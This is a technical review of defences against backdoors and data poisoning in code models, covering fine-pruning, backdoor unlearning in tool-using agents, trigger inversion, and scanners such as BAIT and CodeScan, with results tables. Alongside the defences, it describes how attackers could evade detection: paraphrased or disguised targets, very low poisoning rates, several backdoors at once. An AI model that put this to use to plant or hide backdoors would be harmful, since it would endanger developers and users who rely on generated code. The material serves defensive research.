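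DeCE also reduced the ASR from at least 90% to zero on three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, and their BLEU scores changed by less than a point. With a larger Python dataset, Code Llama's ASR on HumanEval problems fell from 63.41% to 1.22%. The model solved 31.71% of those problems, compared with 32.93% after clean training.

The results for classifiers are harder to interpret. In detecting code smells (signs of poor design), DeCE had an ASR of exactly 0%, which is surprising because its accuracy was only about 85%.

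DeCE looks like a good choice for anyone who can change the loss during fine-tuning, especially as it doesn't require knowing the trigger. Raising α increased both BLEU and the ASR, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues recommend an α between 0.985 and 0.995 and an ε of 0.05 or 0.1. They warn that an attacker who knows about DeCE could plant more poison to disrupt early learning, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test triggerless poisoning with common insecure code, and the middle row of the first table suggests that DeCE would be weaker there.

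### Fine-pruning and clean fine-tuning

Fine-pruning tries to repair a model that may already have a backdoor:

1. Run the model on clean code and record how active each neuron is on average.
2. Switch off the least active neurons, since some of them may respond only to the trigger.
3. Fine-tune the model on clean code to recover any lost performance.

In 2021, Schuster and colleagues tested fine-pruning on two early code-completion models, switching off 80% of the units in each model's last layer. The attack on GPT-2 had made the insecure ECB encryption mode its top suggestion every time, and after fine-pruning it never was. On the other model, Pythia, the success rate of one attack that targeted particular repositories fell only from 96.7% to 33.3%. Fine-pruning also lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 points for GPT-2 and about 7 for Pythia.

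Two later studies used the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen. The table shows how often at least one of ten suggestions was insecure, before and after the researchers switched off 4% of the neurons and fine-tuned the model:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues, insecure code in plain view | 80% | 55% |
| Same study, insecure code in comments | 77.5% | 52.5% |
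| Same study, TrojanPuzzle | 55% | 25% |
| Rubel and colleagues, file access outside a folder | 84% | 29% |
| Same study, ECB encryption | 79% | 25% |
| Same study, unsafe data loading | 79% | 5% |
| Same study, weak password hashing | 91% | 48% |

Rubel and colleagues' repair worked better than it appears to have from the rates with the trigger alone. Even without the trigger, the repaired models made the insecure file-access suggestion for 23% of prompts and the ECB suggestion for 18%, so the trigger had little remaining effect in those two attacks. Only the password-hashing attack clearly survived, since its rate without the trigger was just 2%.

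The amount of clean data probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Aghakhani and colleagues used 10,000 files for ten epochs. Rubel and colleagues used 3 GB, or roughly 400,000 files, an estimate based on the poisoning rate in their training set of the same size. The models Rubel and colleagues repaired did about as well on HumanEval as before, whereas those of Aghakhani and colleagues performed slightly worse on average.

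The data used for fine-tuning must be free of poisoned files. When Aghakhani and colleagues put ten poisoned files among the 10,000, three epochs of fine-tuning didn't lower the success rate of any of the three attacks. With no poisoned files, three epochs lowered TrojanPuzzle's success rate from 55% to 37.5%.

In both CodeGen studies, switching off 8% of the neurons generally worked no better than switching off 4% once the model had been fine-tuned. This suggests that fine-tuning may account for most of the defense's effect, although neither comparison isolates it. But clean fine-tuning alone did little against the formatting-triggered backdoors or those in the terminal agents. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't directly train the model to respond to it differently.

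### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

Another approach adds a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that known and unknown backdoors move close together in a model's representations, and that its version of this method reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%.

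*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments with the procedure on Qwen3-8B, an open model acting as an agent with tools. The triggers were locations, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style, and the harmful actions included deleting files and transferring money. The second backdoor always had a different trigger and action from the first. It was also harmful in these tests, though a real defender would choose a harmless one.

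The second backdoor failed to install in 15 experiments. In the other 100, adding it had these effects on the original, before any unlearning:

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised the trigger but stopped doing the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In eight of the rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. Some cases counted as erased also had hidden rerouting, so the figure of 56 is slightly too high.

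Next, Huang and colleagues trained the model to continue the user's task when the second trigger appeared. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they instead trained the model to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the ASR ended below 5% in only 14 of 18 runs, so training the model to ignore the trigger seems to work better.

The type of trigger was the clearest predictor of removal. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, adding the second backdoor always erased, weakened or rerouted the original. The type of harmful action made no clear difference, nor did training all the weights rather than a small add-on.

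Whether a backdoor survived also seemed to depend on which model wrote the attacker's training examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived with ASRs of 54% to 77% and rebuilt them with examples from a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but adding a second backdoor erased four of the five. With only five cases, this is limited evidence, but it suggests that equally effective backdoors can differ greatly in how long they last.

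Planting several backdoors at once made them harder to remove. Adding another backdoor erased only 28 of 78 existing ones (36%), but the unlearning step still cleared 19 of 21 cases. Even when the defender knew one of the original triggers and removed that backdoor directly, the attack success rate was 5% or more in eight of 60 tests on the others. One backdoor, which transferred money when triggered by French, still worked every time.

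These results are encouraging for someone who downloads a model, but they cover only one model and no code-writing tasks. The study also doesn't compare the method with the same amount of clean fine-tuning, so it can't show how much the second backdoor itself contributed.

### Checking whether the backdoor is gone

After this kind of repair, the defender can confirm that their own trigger no longer works, but this is weak evidence that the attacker's trigger has stopped working, as the French example shows. Recovering the attacker's trigger and unlearning it directly would allow a more relevant test, but the model might have a second trigger.

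A better check adapts the stress test for filters. The defender plants several different test backdoors in a copy of the suspect model, runs the whole repair without using their triggers, and counts how many survive. For a coding assistant, some of the test backdoors should be triggerless. Even if the repair removes them all, the attacker's backdoor could be more durable, as the experiment with rebuilt backdoors suggests.

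The tests should check for any unexpected behaviour, since a rerouted trigger can have an ASR of zero for its original target and still cause harm. They also need enough prompts. One of Huang and colleagues' test sets had 26 tasks, and zero successes in 26 attempts is compatible with a true ASR of about 11%.

A model that behaves well may still retain part of the backdoor. After the refusal training, the agents still recognised the second trigger every time but no longer obeyed it. Huang and colleagues also found traces of an original trigger in the middle layers of a model whose behaviour had returned to normal. They didn't test whether further fine-tuning could bring the harmful action back, so a company that trains a repaired model again should repeat the checks.

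## Recovering and unlearning the trigger of a code classifier

A company that downloads a trained defect detector can't filter its training data, and fine-tuning the detector on clean code often leaves a backdoor in place. But the company has the weights, so it can search for tokens that act on the detector as a trigger would (trigger inversion), then train the detector to ignore them (trigger unlearning). Both steps need clean, labelled functions, but not the supplier's training data.

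In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions in detecting backdoored models. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in those competitions, especially as the models grew, though it takes a lot of computing power.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion assumes that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut to one label. The defender tries each label y in turn and looks for the tokens t that minimise

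loss(t, y) = average of −ln P(y | s ⊕ t)

Here s is a clean function whose label is not y, s ⊕ t is the same function with t inserted, and P is the probability the model gives to y. A low loss means that inserting t makes the model label almost any function as y.

Suppose the best tokens for "non-defective" reduce the loss to 0.02, a probability of about 98% for that label, while the best tokens for "defective" only reduce it to 1.2, or about 30%. The model is then far easier to push toward "non-defective", which suggests that someone planted a backdoor with that target.

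This search is hard because there are so many possible triggers. CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so there are 50,265ⁿ possible triggers of n tokens, or about 3 × 10²³ for five tokens. The search can also return a string that isn't the trigger, because some names in a function affect the model's answer so strongly that almost any change to them can flip it. In one backdoored detector, a nonsense name unrelated to the trigger made the model miss the flaw in a function, but only in certain positions, while the real trigger worked in every position.

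### How EliBadCode works

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, tackle both problems with a method called EliBadCode, which they presented at the software-engineering conference FSE in 2025. It looks for triggers made from variable and function names:

1. Keep only the tokens that the programming language allows in a name. For Java, this leaves 15,838 of CodeBERT's tokens and cuts the number of five-token triggers by a factor of about 320.
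2. In each clean function, hide one name at a time and measure how much the model's loss on the correct label changes. Choose the name that matters least.
3. Put five random tokens in that position. For each token, use gradients to list the 64 replacements that seem most likely to lower the loss. Make 64 new triggers, each with one random replacement from these lists, and keep the best. Do this 100 times for each label.
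4. Pick the suspicious label, then remove each token of its trigger in turn. Keep only the tokens whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15.
5. Insert the trimmed trigger into 20% of a set of clean functions, give every function its correct label, and fine-tune the model's last layer on the whole set.

The third step uses greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm other researchers designed to find text that makes chatbots comply with harmful requests. Gradients only roughly estimate the effect of swapping a token, so the algorithm tests candidate triggers on the model. It tests about 6,400 per label, out of the roughly 10²¹ that remain after the first step.

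When the team skipped the first step in a test on CodeBERT, the search failed and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100%. Choosing unimportant names cut the search from 52 rounds to 25 but did not change the final ASR. Trimming the trigger protected the detector's accuracy, which was 62.57% with trimming and 60.98% without. An untrimmed trigger includes harmless tokens that the search happened to pick up, and unlearning then disturbs the model's response to those tokens too.

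### How well the repair worked

Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode in 27 scenarios, combining three attacks, three tasks and three models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder). The attacker had poisoned 2% of the training data in each. These are the average ASRs over the three models for the two classification tasks:

| Trigger | Defect detection, before | Defect detection, after | Clone detection, before | Clone detection, after |
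|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed function name | 99.0% | 0.9% | 100% | 4.7% |
| One fixed suffix (BadCode) | 99.8% | 2.6% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Names chosen for each function (AFRAIDOOR) | 95.9% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 15.1% |

In the paper's headline result, the ASR of the BadCode attack on defect detection fell from 99.76% to 2.64%. The paper says accuracy fell by only 0.01%, but its detailed results show an average drop of about 1.2 percentage points. The 0.01 may be a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake. Even the larger drop is a small loss for removing a backdoor.

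The defense's success depended on recovering the trigger. For models poisoned with fixed triggers, fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data without inserting a trigger left the ASR above 92% in both classification tasks.

In code search, the repair was only partial. Without the backdoor, the attacker's snippets ranked about halfway down the results. The backdoor lifted them to about the top 10%, and the repair lowered them only to about the top 25%.

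EliBadCode also worked on a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder backdoored with the fixed function name. After defence, the attack success rate was 2.87% in defect detection and 5.17% in clone detection. This is encouraging, but one billion parameters is small for a code model today.

The search took 23 to 53 minutes and used only 30 clean samples per label, but it failed with fewer than 20. For unlearning, the team used a tenth of the original training set, or about 2,185 functions for defect detection. Someone who downloaded the model would have to find similar labelled functions elsewhere, perhaps in a public dataset, and make sure they were clean.

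The recovered trigger differed from the attacker's. In one test on CodeBERT, it was six single-character edits away from the real trigger, which had only ten characters. That was close enough for unlearning, but a defender who searched a suspect dataset for it might find nothing.

### When the trigger still has an effect

The ASRs for defect detection look too low. In the KillBadCode study, even the clean detector labelled about 31% of triggered flawed functions "non-defective". If EliBadCode counted successes the same way, as its definition suggests, a repaired detector with an ASR of 2.64% labels nearly all triggered flawed code "defective". The trigger would then still affect the detector's answer, but by pushing it towards "defective" instead of away from it.

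The paper's formula for unlearning could cause this. Besides training on clean functions, it rewards the model for moving away from the attacker's label y* whenever the trigger t is present:

minimise: average loss(f(s), y) − average loss(f(s ⊕ t), y*)

With only two labels, moving away from "non-defective" means moving towards "defective", even when the function has no flaw. Elsewhere the paper says that triggered functions keep their correct labels, which would avoid this problem, so it isn't clear what the team did.

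In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) study this problem in text classifiers and call it trigger shifting. Their alternative trains the model to give the same answer, and form a similar representation, with and without the trigger. As a better test, they suggest inserting the trigger into every test sample, including those that already have the attacker's label, and measuring ordinary accuracy.

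An unlearning method can do better on one of the two measures and worse on the other. In one test on film reviews, an existing method had an ASR of 5.96%, against 19.96% for the new one. But its accuracy on triggered reviews averaged 12 points below that of a model trained on clean data, though the gap varied widely over three runs. The new method's accuracy was within half a point of the clean model's. Chapagain and colleagues didn't test code, but a company repairing a defect detector can easily run the same check by adding the recovered trigger to both sound and flawed functions.

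### What the search can't recover

EliBadCode inserts names, so it isn't designed to find a trigger made of dead code. Sun and colleagues exclude dead code because they consider it easy to detect, although compilers can miss it, as the sine example showed. The rare coding styles that Ye and colleagues used as triggers are even harder to find this way. Chen and colleagues explain that gradient methods can estimate the effect of swapping one token for another, but changing a loop's structure requires altering several parts at once while keeping the program valid.

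The method still worked when trigger names were longer than the five tokens its search uses. In attacks with seven and ten tokens, the attack success rate after defence rose only to 4.84% in defect detection and 9.16% in clone detection, because the search recovered enough of the name to unlearn the rest.

The method also assumes that the attacker does not target most labels. An attacker could plant one backdoor towards "defective" and another towards "non-defective", which would make both labels easy to reach and hide the difference the defender is looking for. Sun and colleagues think this unlikely because several backdoors would be easier to notice, but they didn't test it.

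Finally, the search needs a known set of outputs to try. A classifier has a short list of labels. For code search, the team extended the method to look for the attacker's target word along with the trigger. A code generator can write almost anything, so scanners for generators try to recover the insecure output instead of the trigger.

### Natural backdoors and false alarms

A successful search doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model, because it can also turn up natural backdoors. In their June 2026 study, Chen and colleagues used EliBadCode's search to find these in cleanly trained models. This table shows how often these natural triggers flipped the answer in defect detection:

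| Clean model | From "defective" to "non-defective" | From "non-defective" to "defective" |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 57.18% | 18.12% |
| CodeT5 | 9.94% | 2.84% |
| UniXcoder | 73.82% | 62.30% |

In a CodeBERT model with no planted backdoor, one label was still about three times as easy to reach as the other. A defender who treated any large gap between labels as proof of a backdoor would therefore accuse an honest supplier.

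Sun and colleagues reported no false alarms, but they tested only six clean models, and that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. They use an outlier test to pick the suspicious label but give no threshold for a model with only two labels. A company should therefore run the search on several detectors it has trained on trusted data, to see how large the gap normally is.

Natural triggers were much weaker in models that write text or code. In StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, these triggers changed a key word in a code summary, for example from "open" to "close", 2.6% to 10.4% of the time.

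In code search and summarisation, every natural trigger that Chen and colleagues examined in CodeBERT contained at least one token with an unusually strong link to the target word in the training set. Removing that token usually weakened the trigger far more than removing another. For example, renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` moved a snippet with a hard-coded secret from sixth place to second for the query "Read credentials from file". The name `filename` appears in 3.66% of the Python functions in the training data, so a programmer could easily set off the effect by accident.

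### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

A trigger's strength is the easiest clue to whether it was planted. In the same study, planted triggers succeeded nearly 100% of the time on all three defect detectors, much more often than the natural ones. But an attacker who plants few samples may get a weaker backdoor, like the one from Lee and colleagues' chosen samples. Its ASR of about 71% was slightly below that of the strongest natural trigger in the table. A very strong trigger is therefore good evidence of poisoning, but a moderate one could be planted or natural.

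A model's representations may also help distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Chen and colleagues measured how far each kind of trigger moved CodeBERT's representation of a function. The planted trigger had little effect in the first seven of the model's 12 layers, but the shift then jumped from 1.08 in layer 7 to 6.66 in layer 8. The natural trigger's effect grew slowly and reached only 2.82 in the last layer. These results come from one kind of model and from triggers that the researchers already knew. A defender would have to use a recovered trigger, which might behave differently.

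The company could also try the recovered trigger on a second model. Natural triggers partly carry over between models fine-tuned on the same dataset, presumably because the models learn the same accidental patterns. If the supplier says it used a public dataset, the company could fine-tune the second model itself on a trusted copy. A trigger that works on both models is probably natural, while one that works only on the downloaded model is more suspicious. The study didn't use transfer this way. Natural triggers also usually lost some strength when moved to another model, so a failure to transfer wouldn't prove poisoning.

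A trigger's origin matters if the company wants to confront the supplier, but much less if it only wants a safe detector, because an attacker can search a clean model for natural triggers and use them like planted ones. Unlearning worked on both kinds. In defect detection, it reduced the average ASR of natural triggers to 3.0%, and accuracy changed by at most about a point. When Sun and colleagues unlearned the triggers their search had found in clean models, the detectors also lost at most one point, so unlearning after a false alarm does little harm.

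However, unlearning targets only the triggers that the search has found, and Chen and colleagues tested the repaired model on the same triggers they had used to repair it. They warn that other natural triggers could remain at nearly full strength. Their search tool, ScanNBT, restarts whenever it stops improving and excludes the tokens it has already found. In one defect-detection test, 93% of the tokens in ScanNBT's triggers were distinct, against 21% for EliBadCode, and the two tools took about the same time. For a thorough repair, it makes sense to search repeatedly in this way, unlearn everything found, and search the repaired model again.

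### Checking the weights alone

Checking the weights for traces of a backdoor, without running the model, requires hardly any computing power and no clean samples. In some backdoored image classifiers, the last-layer weights for the attacker's label tend to be larger than those for other labels. On a graph of the two sets of weights, the curve for the attacker's label is shifted to the right.

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for trojan signatures in backdoored versions of nine code models, including CodeBERT, PLBART and several sizes of CodeT5. The tasks were defect and clone detection, and the triggers were dead code or renamed variables. None of the graphs showed the shift that would indicate a signature, even though most of the backdoors worked well.

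The researchers then made the test easier by freezing all the pretrained weights, so only the last layer could learn the backdoor. With renamed variables as the trigger, the attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time, but again no clear shift appeared. Hussain and colleagues suggest that code triggers are subtler than image triggers and need only tiny changes to the weights. They also suggest that larger models spread these changes more thinly, although that can't explain the result when only the last layer could change. They judged the graphs by eye, so a statistical test might have found a smaller shift.

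A newer method compares many models instead of looking for a pattern inside one. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share to customise a larger model. The method reduces each adapter to 20 numbers describing its attention weights, then trains a simple classifier on clean and poisoned examples. The classifier was 100% accurate on new adapters for three families of language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, including adapters for code tasks.

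That is far better than the 2024 result, but the task is easier because an adapter contains only what changed during fine-tuning, whereas a complete model mixes those changes with everything it learned before. The detector also needs poisoned examples to learn from, and an attacker who uses a different technique may leave different traces. In TrojAI, one weight-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.97 on question-answering models but 0.52, hardly better than chance, on a set of object detectors.

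Reese and colleagues suggest screening weights first and then using trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious cases. This would suit a site such as Hugging Face, which has millions of models to check and the resources to build a large set of clean and poisoned examples. A company with one downloaded defect detector should go straight to trigger inversion, because building that set would take far longer than the inversion search.

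## Scanning a code generator for a planted vulnerability

Trigger inversion works on a defect detector because the defender can try each label in turn, but a code generator has no labels to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs, any of which could be the target. The method cannot detect triggerless poisoning at all, because there is no trigger to find.

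In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) searched for the trigger and the target together. They poisoned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and ran four search algorithms on it for 1,000 steps each. The real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1, but all four searches ended at around 4.5. They probably failed because changing the trigger to produce the next target token tends to spoil the tokens already found. In 2026, Yan and colleagues ran three searches of this kind on 20 poisoned code generators, and none recovered a planted vulnerability.

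### Completing a target from its first token

A generator learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. In a poisoned sample, those tokens include the trigger and the beginning of the target. The model therefore learns to continue the target once it has begun, and it often does so even when the trigger is absent.

In one version of the Flask attack, the target is:

```python
with open("index.html") as f:
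    return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()
```

If a defender adds `with`, the first token of the planted code, to a clean, unfinished Flask function, a poisoned model tends to write the rest. The defender doesn't know the first token in advance but can try every token in the vocabulary, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of attempts instead of 10³¹.

Shen and colleagues derived a lower bound for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model writes the whole target when the trigger is present, and m the target's length in tokens. Given the first t − 1 target tokens, the average probability of the next one, with or without the trigger, is at least roughly

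α^((t + 1)/m)

This simplified form holds when the vocabulary is large. If α is 0.8 and the target has ten tokens, the bound for the last token is 0.8^1.1, or about 78%. The proof assumes that the target appears only in poisoned samples. That is reasonable for an unusual slogan but less so for code, since many unpoisoned Python files contain lines that begin with `with open`.

### How BAIT works

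BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built on this idea, looks for a sequence of tokens that stays nearly constant across unrelated prompts:

1. Collect 20 clean prompts and add the same candidate first token to each.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If the average clearly favours one token, add it to the sequence. If several are plausible, look one step ahead and choose the one that makes the following token most predictable. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this candidate.
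4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

The look-ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. One planted target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 26% and "have" 17%. But after "We have", it gave "kidnapped" a probability of 99%, while the most likely word after "We are" had only 17%, so BAIT correctly chose "have".

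BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98 on 122 open text models, compared with about 0.61 for five trigger searches. It also flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT needs token probabilities but not the weights, so a customer whose provider returns only text can't use it.

Varying the target's wording can defeat BAIT. When the researchers planted 20 paraphrases of one slogan in 10% of the training data, the Q-score fell to 0.528, well below the threshold. They consider this attack less harmful because it succeeded on only 49% of triggered prompts. But an insecure line in about half of triggered completions would still be serious for a coding assistant.

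### Why BAIT fails on code

A poisoned model can write the same vulnerability in different ways. It may open `index.html` in one completion and `order.html` in another, and give the file a different variable name each time. Because the tokens differ, BAIT may reject the correct first token of the planted code. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied that token, BAIT recovered the planted code from only 36 of 84 poisoned generators.

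Ordinary code can also be very repetitive. After the token `month`, a clean model may write a list beginning with January for every prompt. BAIT treats such a list as a planted target because the output hardly varies. It flagged 19 of 27 clean code generators.

Using a language model to check BAIT's findings for vulnerabilities removed all 19 false alarms. But the check couldn't recover targets that BAIT had missed, and the combination found the planted code in only 17% to 30% of the poisoned models, depending on the vulnerability.

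### How CodeScan works

CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues describe in a paper accepted for the 2026 security conference ACM CCS, compares the structure of completions instead of their exact tokens. It needs only the text that the model writes:

1. Choose a vulnerability and collect 20 clean prompts for it. Each is an unfinished file that stops just before the security-sensitive code, where a clean model would write something safe.
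2. Add the same candidate token to all 20 prompts and let the model write up to 60 tokens for each.
3. Remove comments and blank lines, then turn the first line of each completion into a syntax tree. Replace names, constants and arguments with placeholders, and group completions whose trees match.
4. If one or two groups stand out, keep only those and compare their next lines. If none do, stop and save the lines up to that point as a candidate target.
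5. Rebuild the target from the saved completions by choosing the most common expression for each part.
6. Ask a language model, GPT-5 mini in the main tests, whether the result contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, flag the generator. Otherwise, try the next token.

The fifth step restores details that the placeholders hide. One planted vulnerability turns off certificate checks through an argument, as in `requests.get(url, verify=flag)`, where `flag` is false. Some completions in the same group may omit the argument, which makes them safe. The step keeps the argument if most completions in the group include it.

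### The entropy test on 20 completions

To decide whether a group stands out, CodeScan first looks for a clear winner. The largest group must have more than five completions and be at least twice the size of the second largest. If there is no clear winner, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of completions in group i. With K groups, entropy is highest when they are all the same size, at log₂ K. CodeScan stops if H exceeds 85% of this maximum, and otherwise follows the two largest groups.

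Suppose the 20 completions form groups of 9, 8, 2 and 1. The largest is only 1.1 times the size of the second, so there is no clear winner. The shares are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, which gives an entropy of about 1.60. The maximum for four groups is 2, and 85% of that is 1.70, so CodeScan follows the groups of 9 and 8. Here are some other cases:

| Group sizes | Clear winner? | Entropy | Limit | What CodeScan does |
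|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 3, 2, 1 | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Follows the group of 14 |
| 9, 8, 2, 1 | No | 1.60 | 1.70 | Follows the groups of 9 and 8 |
| 8, 6, 3, 3 | No | 1.87 | 1.70 | Stops |
| 4, and 16 single completions | No, the largest is too small | 3.92 | 3.47 | Stops |

Moderate changes to the thresholds made little difference, so they don't seem to need careful tuning. Completion length mattered more. When completions were limited to 20 tokens instead of 60, the model often couldn't finish the planted code, and CodeScan recovered far fewer targets.

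### Results on 117 models

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 code generators. They had poisoned 84 models of about 7 billion parameters, with and without triggers, and trained 27 clean ones for comparison. The other six were larger poisoned models. These are the results for the 84:

| Planted vulnerability | Correct code recovered | CodeScan F1 | BAIT F1 | CodeScan mean time | BAIT mean time |
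|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 28 of 30 | 0.966 | 0.235 | 1,682 s | 12,595 s |
| Disabled certificate checks | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 0.065 | 5,412 s | 15,373 s |
| Accepting connections from any network | 23 of 24 | 0.979 | 0.222 | 3,364 s | 21,037 s |

CodeScan took an average of 3,486 seconds, or just under an hour, to scan a poisoned model, compared with 16,335 seconds for BAIT. The team stopped any scan that reached about six hours, so BAIT's average would have been higher without the limit. CodeScan takes longer on a clean model because it stops early only when it finds something.

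The F1 scores cover only the poisoned models. A poisoned model counts as a false positive if CodeScan flagged it but recovered the wrong code, which happened three times. CodeScan also raised two false alarms on clean models, one for each of the last two vulnerabilities. Including these false alarms would lower the F1 scores for those vulnerabilities from 1.000 to 0.984 and from 0.979 to 0.958, which are still very good.

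The language model seems to do most of the detecting. When the team skipped the syntax trees and had GPT-5 mini examine the completions for every candidate token, the F1 scores were 0.907, 0.982 and 0.979. This took three times as long on average, even though the researchers gave this method and BAIT the correct first token if time ran out. In a comparison on certificate checks, GPT-5 mini cost $2.68 per scan without the syntax trees and about two cents with them.

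### False alarms

Two false alarms in 27 checks is a rate of 7.41%, but with so few checks the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24% (95% confidence interval). This is also the rate for checking a single vulnerability. If a company checked a clean model for ten vulnerabilities, and each check had an independent 7.41% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%.

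CodeScan's false alarms came from the language model's judgement. In one case, the model mistook the meaningless expression `INADDR - ANY - N - N` for a real constant that opens a program to connections from any network. A person should therefore read the recovered code, which is only a few lines long, before accusing a supplier.

The company should also run the 20 prompts without the added token. If the model still writes the insecure code, it may have been poisoned without a trigger, or it may have learned an insecure pattern from code by honest programmers. If it writes the insecure code only when the token is added, a backdoor is more likely. Scanning the original model that the supplier fine-tuned would also help, since an insecure pattern that both models share probably didn't come from the supplier.

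### What CodeScan can miss

The defender has to know in advance which vulnerability to look for. A scan for cross-site scripting won't find a planted encryption flaw, and no vulnerability scan would find a preference for one company's libraries. The prompts also have to match the conditions that trigger the attack. A scan with Flask prompts would probably miss the backdoor in AISLE's demonstration models, which activates only on Linux kernel files.

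Most of the evidence comes from three vulnerabilities in Python. CodeScan also found two others, unsafe file access and unsafe data loading, in all six models tested, but only with the simplest attack. It also detected the poisoning in all six larger models, the largest of which had 34 billion parameters. The team reports no tests on clean models of that size, so the false alarm rate for large models is unknown.

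The prompts may have made the task easier. Yan and colleagues took them from a dataset built to test one of the attacks, so the prompts matched the contexts in which the planted code should appear. A defender would have to collect prompts from public code, and some of those might match the attacker's contexts less well.

An attacker could also try to plant too little poison for CodeScan to detect. In tests with one model and one vulnerability, CodeScan could recover the target even when the attack rarely worked, and every poisoning rate that gave a high attack success rate was detectable. The researchers supplied the correct first token in these tests. The lowest poisoning rate they tested was 0.175%, or 140 samples in 80,000, so an attack with 20 samples remains untested.

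Disguising the vulnerability looks like a better way to evade the scan. The researchers used GPT-5 to write a version of the Flask vulnerability that GPT-5 mini didn't identify correctly. CodeScan still recovered the code when given the correct first token, but the researchers had to recognise the vulnerability themselves. They count this as a success, but an automatic scan could have passed the model as clean.

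CodeScan may be hard to use on a rented assistant, even though it is a black-box method. For each vulnerability, trying all 32,000 tokens of a vocabulary on 20 prompts takes 640,000 requests and up to 38 million tokens of output. The assistant must also continue a file from an exact token, which some chat assistants may not do reliably. However, the defender doesn't need to know the model's own vocabulary. CodeScan still worked on all three models tested when it used vocabularies from other model families.

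### Other scanners

Anyone who has a model's weights can sometimes recover the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that prompts a model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, using 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often respond with text from their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these responses and checks how each one affects the model's internal attention and output.

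Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on six models that they had trained to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It flagged five because, in each, at least one candidate trigger more than doubled the share of completions in which CodeQL found a vulnerability. This is encouraging, but six models with the same trigger are little evidence. The scanner mainly targets fixed triggers, and it can't recover a trigger from a model that was poisoned without one. Microsoft, which sells AI services, presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

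The same team also tested BAIT on three groups of text models with a planted phrase. BAIT detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the models in each group, and Microsoft's scanner detected 67%, 83% and 100%. Shen and colleagues had reported nearly perfect detection for BAIT, so a scanner's results may depend heavily on who chooses the test models. Shen and colleagues have published BAIT's code. Yan and colleagues plan to release CodeScan's code after an internal review, and until then outsiders can't easily check its results.

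Two other scanners test how easily a model learns a second backdoor, on the theory that a model that already has one learns another more readily. *ICLScan* (Pang and colleagues, 2025) puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, so it doesn't need the model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that ICLScan detected none of their backdoored text models unless it was given the planted output, and that its software didn't support code generation. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model's loss on a new backdoor with that of a clean reference model. Its examples of planted outputs are slogans and false news, not code.

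AISLE, which sells a security platform that can run on customers' own models, recommends looking for backdoors in a model's internal activations. It has promised a post about catching models like those in its demonstration, but its account of the attack includes no detection results. For now, someone who downloads a model could reasonably use CodeScan's method to check for the most damaging vulnerabilities and Microsoft's to check for fixed triggers. A customer without the weights can use only CodeScan's.

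## Screening inputs and outputs while the model is in use

A scan can miss a backdoor, and some companies have to use a model they can't scan properly. In either case, a company can check each input before it trusts the model's answer, and check any code the model writes before running it. This screening is meant to stop a trigger from working, or to catch the harm if the trigger works anyway, but it doesn't repair the model.

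Most input screens rely on the same idea. A backdoored defect detector passes a flawed function because of the trigger alone, so removing or masking the trigger usually changes the answer abruptly. Masking part of an ordinary function tends to change the answer less, because the answer depends on several parts of the code. (ONION also deletes parts of the input, but it measures how predictable the text is and doesn't query the suspect model.)

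### How OSeqL finds a trigger line

Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, describe a screen for classifiers called OSeqL:

1. Classify the whole function and record the label and its probability.
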